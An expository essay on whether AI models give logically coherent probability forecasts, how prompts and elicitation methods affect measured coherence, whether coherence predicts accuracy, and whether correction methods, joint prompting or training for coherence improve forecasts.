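A ranking also has to hold when the tester words the questions differently. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their fifteen models. Most of the remarks made it significantly more incoherent, the worst by roughly a factor of ten. Even mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had an effect. The largest increases in incoherence came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark that the user's gut feeling was around 70%.

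The last remark could cause contradictions. Suppose it moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. An event at 40% rises to 43%, and its complement at 60% rises to 61%, so the two add up to 104% even though neither answer looks unreasonable by itself.

Relevant information also made the forecasts less coherent. Naming the company had a small effect, and adding a news headline had a large one. A headline could easily make individual forecasts more accurate but the whole set less coherent, because the model may use it differently in each session. A coherence test could therefore wrongly rank a well-informed system below a poorly informed one.

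Measured coherence also depends on how the tester gets probabilities from the model. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that the open model Qwen3.8-27B assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word with the probabilities it stated as numbers when asked. For a statement and its negation, the totals missed 100% by an average of 29 percentage points with next-word probabilities and 12 with stated numbers. With next-word probabilities, the model leaned towards "no" on both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas with stated numbers it more often leaned towards "yes" on both.

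The main subject of that study was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text. The sum of Jev's probabilities differed from 100% by only 6 points on average. The label it rated most probable also matched the reference answer on 64% of items, compared with 56% for Qwen. This fits the idea that coherent models are more accurate, but the comparison covers only two systems, and the questions were about interpreting texts, not predicting the future.

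Some features of a model's incoherence are more stable, such as whether its probabilities of success and failure add up to more or less than 100%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for both probabilities in 60 invented scenarios. The totals ranged from about 117% for GLM-4.7-flash to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a further test on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, the researchers added one sentence of good or bad news, such as whether a company's founder had relevant experience. Estimates differed by 20 to 26 points between the good and bad versions, but GPT-5.4's totals stayed above 100% and Sonnet's stayed below. The scenarios have no outcomes, so the study can't show whether models with totals near 100% forecast better.

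How coherent a model looks can depend on the check used. Five of the models looked nearly coherent on one check, rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in at most 10% of answers. But when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, they moved a probability the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases.

These results suggest that a coherence score depends on the prompt, the way answers are read and the set of questions, as well as on the model. Filbry and colleagues found that just asking the questions in one conversation instead of several made most contradictions disappear. A fair ranking has to hold everything but the model fixed, and preferably repeat the comparison with several prompts to see whether the order changes.

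### Contradictions as a warning about single answers

Someone who already relies on one model has a different use for coherence checks. They want to know which of its answers to distrust.

Potash's results give some support to coherence as a test of forecasting skill. Within each of the seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 log-odds as when it was below 0.1.

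Part of the link between incoherence and error is arithmetic. The errors in a model's direct and implied answers must add up to at least the residual, which is the gap between the two answers, just as the errors in the three election forecasts must total at least 15 points.

This alone can produce a sizeable correlation. If the direct and implied answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.36, even if every question were equally hard. The correlations that Potash found are higher than this, but not by a great deal. (If the two answers tended to be wrong in the same direction, arithmetic would explain less.)

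The mix of questions probably contributes too. The models' average error was around 0.1 log-odds on prompts that gave every probability as a number, and about 0.7 on prompts that used words such as "usually". Residuals were also larger on most of the verbal questions. Pooling the two kinds therefore makes larger residuals look like a good sign of larger errors, but a user could have told which questions were harder by reading them.

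A large residual still works as a warning of error, even though the correlation is partly arithmetic. The warning is less useful for the best models because their residuals are rarely large. Of 130 residuals for each model, only two for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5 were above 0.5. The warning also misses many errors. Even when the residual was below 0.1, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

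Results from Li and colleagues hint that the warning may work for some systems and not for others. For 100 of their items, they had labels from 100 people each, so they could measure how much people disagreed about the right answer. Qwen's answers contradicted each other more on the items that people disagreed about (correlation 0.45). For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The two systems' contradictions also tended to fall on different items, even though the systems mostly rated the same labels as likely, so a contradiction isn't simply a sign of a hard question.

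A model's contradictory answers seem to deserve less trust than its other answers. The best evidence for this comes from artificial problems with known probabilities. A real event either happens or doesn't, so it is a much noisier test of a forecast, and a study of real forecasts would need many more questions to detect an equally strong link between contradiction and error.

### Coherence and general ability

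More capable models tend to be better at nearly everything, including arithmetic, logic and forecasting. A tester could therefore use incoherence to rank models correctly by forecasting skill, yet learn nothing more than an ordinary exam would show.

Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The models' error rates on its college-level questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions. Incoherence on all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

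These numbers are enough to calculate a minimum for what incoherence adds. Even if incoherence and exam errors are strongly related, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score, with exam errors held fixed, can't be below

√((0.62² − 0.55²) / (1 − 0.55²)) = 0.34

on the questions from forecasting sites. On the news questions the minimum is 0.33. So in this sample incoherence did add something to MMLU, but with so few forecasters a correlation of 0.34 could easily be due to chance. The frequentist measure, which compares contradictions with the noise expected from a coherent forecaster, had higher correlations with the Brier score (0.85 and 0.66). These raise the minimums to 0.78 and 0.58, which are harder to dismiss.

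MMLU is a crude measure of ability, and the researchers could match its scores to their forecasters only approximately. For example, step-by-step reasoning might make a model both more coherent and more accurate without changing its recorded MMLU score. An apparent benefit of coherence could therefore come from ability that the MMLU scores did not reflect.

Filbry and colleagues show how large such an effect can be. Their models chose experiments to identify an animal or a fictional protein, and updated their probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right answer was, on average, over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player's. With reasoning, newer models did much better at the task and followed Bayes' rule more closely. Better updating may have caused the better results, but reasoning could also have helped in other ways, such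 as by leading the models to choose more informative experiments.

Reasoning for longer doesn't seem to have the same effect as reasoning at all. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led a model to reason for longer produced neither more nor less coherent answers. The amount of reasoning alone therefore can't explain differences in coherence.

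The stock study contains another hint that coherence isn't only general ability. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than every other model tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out much later and are far more capable overall. Accuracy followed coherence closely in that study, so it may have followed general ability less closely. Someone could probably test this with Andrews and Sarkar's data by adding the models' scores on several general tests and repeating the analysis with those scores held fixed.

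A convincing study would need questions about events after the newest model's training data ends. The tester would measure coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so that the two aren't correlated merely because of how they are calculated. The tester would also give every model the same prompts and access to news, and measure ability in several ways with the same reasoning settings as the forecasts. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between coherence and accuracy, after controlling for ability, would require about 85 models. A correlation of 0.5 would require about 30. Even 30 is a lot, because models from the same developer share much of their training and aren't fully independent.

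An easier alternative is to keep the model the same and change the prompt. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt can make a model's forecasts roughly ten times as incoherent without changing its abilities. If the prompts that produce fewer contradictions on one set of questions also produce better Brier scores on another, differences in general ability can't explain the link between coherence and accuracy.

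Neither design shows whether the link holds for forecasts years ahead. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years in the future, and its forecasts were three to four times as incoherent as its forecasts for the next day. The longer-range questions were also more complicated, because they had to allow for companies that leave the stock market. Researchers could begin to test the link by recording today's models' answers to the 2028 benchmark, including the 900 original questions, and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

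## Whether removing incoherence improves forecasts

Replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent set always improves their total Brier score. But researchers who corrected AI forecasts this way often found no improvement on the questions they cared about. This can happen because the guarantee covers only the total score for the set, and people often want the answer to only one question in it.

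Take the forecaster who moves from 40% for A, 35% for B and 60% for "A or B wins" to 35%, 30% and 65%. If A wins, the squared errors change as follows (lower is better).

| Event | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.36 | 0.4225 | +0.0625 |
| B wins | 0.1225 | 0.09 | −0.0325 |
| A or B wins | 0.16 | 0.1225 | −0.0375 |
| Total | 0.6425 | 0.635 | −0.0075 |

Someone who only wanted to know about A is worse off if A wins but better off if A loses, because the error on A then falls from 0.16 to 0.1225. On average, the correction helps them if A's true chance is below 37.5%, halfway between the old forecast and the new one, and hurts them if it is above.

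There is still some reason to expect single forecasts to improve. The 60% for "A or B" and the 35% for B imply 25% for A, so the forecaster has given two estimates of A's chances, 40% directly and 25% by implication. The corrected 35% for A is an average of the two, with twice as much weight on the direct answer. Averaging two estimates usually helps if both are reasonably good.

Suppose the errors in the three forecasts are independent and average zero. If the typical error on each is 5 points, the correction reduces the typical error on A to 4.1 points. But if the typical error on "A or B" is 15 points instead, the correction raises the typical error on A to 6.2 points, although the total error over the three events still falls. If an outdated poll makes both A and "A or B" 10 points too high, the errors cancel in the residual, so the correction doesn't reduce them.

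### Correcting many forecasts at once

Osherson and Vardi's *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006) proposes the coherent approximation principle, which extends this correction to any list of events and any number of forecasters. The principle replaces the forecasts with the coherent set that minimizes the sum of squared changes from all the originals.

*Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) traces the idea to a principle of "minimal mutilation", changing what the experts said as little as possible. If the experts are all coherent and answer the same questions, the result is their ordinary average.

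Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two epidemiologists forecasting a flu pandemic. Amira gives a 50% chance of a pandemic and a 10% chance of no pandemic, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Moving each pair to the nearest coherent pair and then averaging gives a 50% chance of a pandemic, as does averaging first and then correcting the result. The order can matter for other methods. Dividing each probability by its pair's total gives 54% if we correct before averaging and 50% if we average first.

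Finding the exact correction can be impractical for a large set of questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues (2006), in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, made the method practical by correcting the probabilities of related events one small group at a time, repeating until the numbers settle.

For example, suppose the election forecaster also gives 50% to "A does not win". Correcting the original three forecasts gives 35%, 30% and 65%. But A and "A does not win" now add up to 85%, so each rises by 7.5 points, which upsets the first group again. After a few rounds the forecasts settle close to 41% for A, 27% for B, 68% for "A or B" and 59% for "A does not win". No step can worsen the total Brier score, whoever wins. (The final forecasts may still be incoherent if some logical relations span several groups.)

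With three questions, the correction lowered A's forecast from 40% to 35%. With the fourth added, it raises the forecast from 40% to 41%. The correction someone makes to improve a forecast therefore depends heavily on which related questions they happened to ask.

Predd and colleagues tested the fast method on five sets of forecasts about stocks, the economy, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 combinations, such as "X and not Y". Correcting each person's forecasts separately reduced the average Brier score by 9% to 19%. On the stock forecasts, the score fell from 0.309 to 0.273, almost matching the 0.272 from an exact calculation. Pooling and correcting the panel's 1,598 stock forecasts took about 10 seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's original program took hours.

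The theorem guarantees some improvement in these scores. Forecasts for true events also moved further above forecasts for false ones in all five sets, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. This could reflect real knowledge, but it could also come from logic alone, because people often rate "X and Y" too highly and such combinations are usually false. The published scores mix basic events with combinations, so they don't show whether anyone's forecast for a single stock improved. Even after correction, the stock and Houston forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything.

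### Trusting some forecasts more than others

The basic method treats all the forecasts as equally reliable. If one forecast is less reliable, it makes sense to change it more. Suppose the forecaster's typical error on "A or B" is twice as large as on A or B alone. We can then give the squared change to "A or B" a quarter of the weight of the others, which produces 37.5% for A, 32.5% for B and 70% for "A or B". The forecast for "A or B" rises from 60% to 70%, which closes 10 points of the 15-point gap.

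If the polls support 40%, 35% and 75%, the weighted correction lowers the expected total Brier score from 0.6775 to 0.659, compared with 0.67 for the equal correction. But it doesn't always help. If neither candidate wins, the actual total rises from 0.6425 to 0.736. And if the 60% was right and the polls support 32.5% and 27.5% for the two candidates, the weighted correction gives a worse expected score than leaving the forecasts alone.

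When several people make forecasts, the weights can also reflect how many people gave each forecast or how credible each person seems, as in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*.

Statisticians have a similar problem when forecasts of quantities don't add up, and they call the solution reconciliation. A tourism agency might use separate models to forecast 40,000 visitors to the north of a country, 35,000 to the south and 60,000 overall, even though the regional forecasts total 75,000. To give its planners consistent figures, the agency can compare each model's past forecasts with what happened and make larger adjustments to the forecasts from less reliable models.

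Suppose the forecasts are typically off by 3,000 visitors for each region and 6,000 for the country, and the errors are independent and average zero. Weighting by reliability reduces the typical error to about 2,700 for each region and 3,500 for the country, so every forecast improves on average. An election forecaster rarely has a record that would justify such weights, and a new AI system has even less of one.

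### Intelligence analysts and the four tribes

Making probabilities coherent can improve forecasts a lot when people are very incoherent and every question in the set matters. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as his age group and language, and how common each was in every tribe. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

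Half the analysts had to use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach widely. It involves rating how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. These analysts' four probabilities added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the others. The analysts who used the technique were also slightly less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant.

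The researchers calculated the right answers with Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent within each tribe. The analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 23 percentage points. Moving each analyst's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100% reduced the average error to 15 points, a 35% improvement. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points.

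Most of the 35% doesn't reflect any hidden knowledge, though. When the researchers applied the same correction to random numbers, the average error fell from 33 points to 21, or about 36%. The right answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so someone who gave 25% to each tribe would have been off by an average of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical corrected analyst. Someone who ignored the 12 facts and copied the tribes' population shares would have been off by 9.5.

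The correction removed a large source of error but did little to improve the analysts' judgments of which tribe was most likely. An agency that uses all four probabilities would benefit from it and could apply it without retraining anyone. Dividing each probability by the total of the four was even simpler and reduced the average error slightly further, to 13 points.

### Correcting an AI system's answers

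Paleka and colleagues tried to improve single forecasts with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it writes logically related questions, asks a language model each one separately, adjusts the answers together to make them consistent, and reports only the adjusted answer to the original question. The guaranteed improvement may occur in the answers it discards.

Correcting each answer once doesn't make the system coherent. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Correcting the original with the first paraphrase gives about 55%, but correcting the first paraphrase with the second gives about 65%, so the two answers still differ by about 10 points. Repeating the process brings the answers closer together. The researchers proved that if the corrected answers converge to probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%,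 the contradictions on that check disappear.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on questions written from news articles. Incoherence is the average guaranteed profit against an automated market maker. Lower is better in every column.

| Correction | Incoherence on the corrected check | Average incoherence on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
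| Negation, one round | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence, four rounds | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting on negation almost eliminated contradictions between an event and its negation, but it made the forecasts less accurate and the model more incoherent overall. Incoherence on the conditional check, for example, roughly doubled. The correction averages the direct answer with the one implied by the negated question, so the Brier score most likely worsened because the model handled negated questions badly. Yuan and colleagues' attempt to remove contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts also worsened the Brier score.

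The other two corrections helped. Correcting on expected evidence makes the model consider a possibly relevant event, and the researchers had expected this to improve accuracy. But they don't consider the improvement reliable.

It is also unclear whether any improvement comes from coherence. After four rounds, the paraphrase correction is a weighted average of the model's answers to five wordings of one question, and averaging can improve forecasts by reducing noise. A fair comparison would average the same number of answers from the uncorrected model.

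Correcting forecasts on all ten checks becomes expensive when repeated. One round takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost per question at 2 cents for one round and $2,500 for four.

### Asking related questions together

An easier way to remove contradictions is to ask the model all the questions together. Andrews and Sarkar usually asked GPT-OSS-120B about each of 14 stock-return events in a separate session. When they put all 14 in one prompt, incoherence fell almost to zero, about the level that rounding would cause. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing events that were neither complements nor nested increased it.

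Averaging up to five separate answers to each question helped only a little. For 95% of the questions, the model gave the same answer all five times, so there was little random variation to remove. Its contradictions mostly came from stable answers that were inconsistent with each other.

The near-zero result may show only that the model can add. When asked about all 14 events together, it can choose probabilities for the four basic ranges of returns and calculate the other ten from them. This doesn't require a better forecast of the stock, and it doesn't change the model's answer when the next user asks a single question in a new session.

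On the other hand, seeing all the ranges could make the model think about the whole distribution and notice, for example, that it had neglected large losses. Andrews and Sarkar didn't report accuracy for the joint prompt, so their results can't separate these explanations. Someone could separate them by comparing the joint answers with a coherent correction of the separate answers. Both sets would be coherent, so if the joint answers had better Brier scores, arithmetic alone couldn't explain the difference.

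### Training models to be coherent

Developers could instead train a model to give coherent answers. Andrews proposes a penalty based on de Finetti's theorem. The developer invents a set of events with known logical relations, such as combinations of rain and sun in Boston and New York, and asks the model for their probabilities. The penalty is the sure profit per dollar staked, which changes smoothly with the answers.

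No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and Andrews presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. A related 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues would reward consistency as an extra objective when training forecasters. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on its own corrected answers, so that it could produce corrected answers without the extra calls.

The most encouraging result came from rewarding accuracy instead. Chandak and colleagues trained their small model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, and it became more consistent as a by-product. The model gave an answer and the probability q that it was right. One part of its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The other part rewarded right answers directly, because models trained with the probability score alone explored too little on hard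 questions.

Training on outcomes should also make a model more coherent, because forecasts close to the true probabilities can't contradict each other much. Training on coherence alone doesn't reward accuracy.

### When the check becomes the target

Training on a check also makes the check less informative. Among systems not trained to be coherent, contradictions can be a sign of ignorance or careless reasoning. But a developer can eliminate contradictions on negation by adding one line of code that answers every negated question with 100% minus the original forecast. The system then passes the negation check perfectly even though its original forecasts haven't changed, so the check no longer reveals anything about it. Other types of check may still be informative, as they were for ArbitrageForecaster.

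Paleka and colleagues suggest two defences. One is to choose checks at random for each question, which also takes less computation than using all of them. The other is to have an adversary, such as a second model, write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Andrews similarly suggests a second model that designs new problems based on the forecaster's earlier mistakes.

These methods make it much harder for a forecaster to pass coherence checks by learning to satisfy one rule at a time. To stay coherent across unpredictable combinations of questions, its answers have to come from something close to a single probability distribution. But that distribution can still be bad. For example, it could assign A a 100% chance of winning. The adversary may also learn to write ambiguous questions, so someone has to verify the logic of each check.

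The only way to show that removing incoherence improves forecasts is to score them on outcomes. A good experiment would choose the target questions in advance, all about events after the model's training data ends, and score only those questions. It would compare five versions of each forecast:

- the model's single direct answer
- an average of repeated answers, using as many calls as the correction needs
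- an answer given after the model considers the related questions, with no correction
- the coherent correction
- the answer of a copy of the model trained for coherence, tested on kinds of checks that its training left out

If the correction beat the direct answer but not the average of repeated answers, the gain would come from reducing noise. If it beat the average but not the answer given after considering the related questions, the gain would come from the extra thinking.

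The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the model's errors are independent and typically 10 percentage points, and each target question belongs to a group of three like the election's, the correction should improve the target's Brier score by about 0.003 on average. But luck in the outcomes makes the change on any one question vary by about 0.05, so detecting the improvement four times out of five would take roughly 2,000 unrelated target questions. Telling the correction apart from simple averaging would probably take more questions, because the difference is likely to be smaller.
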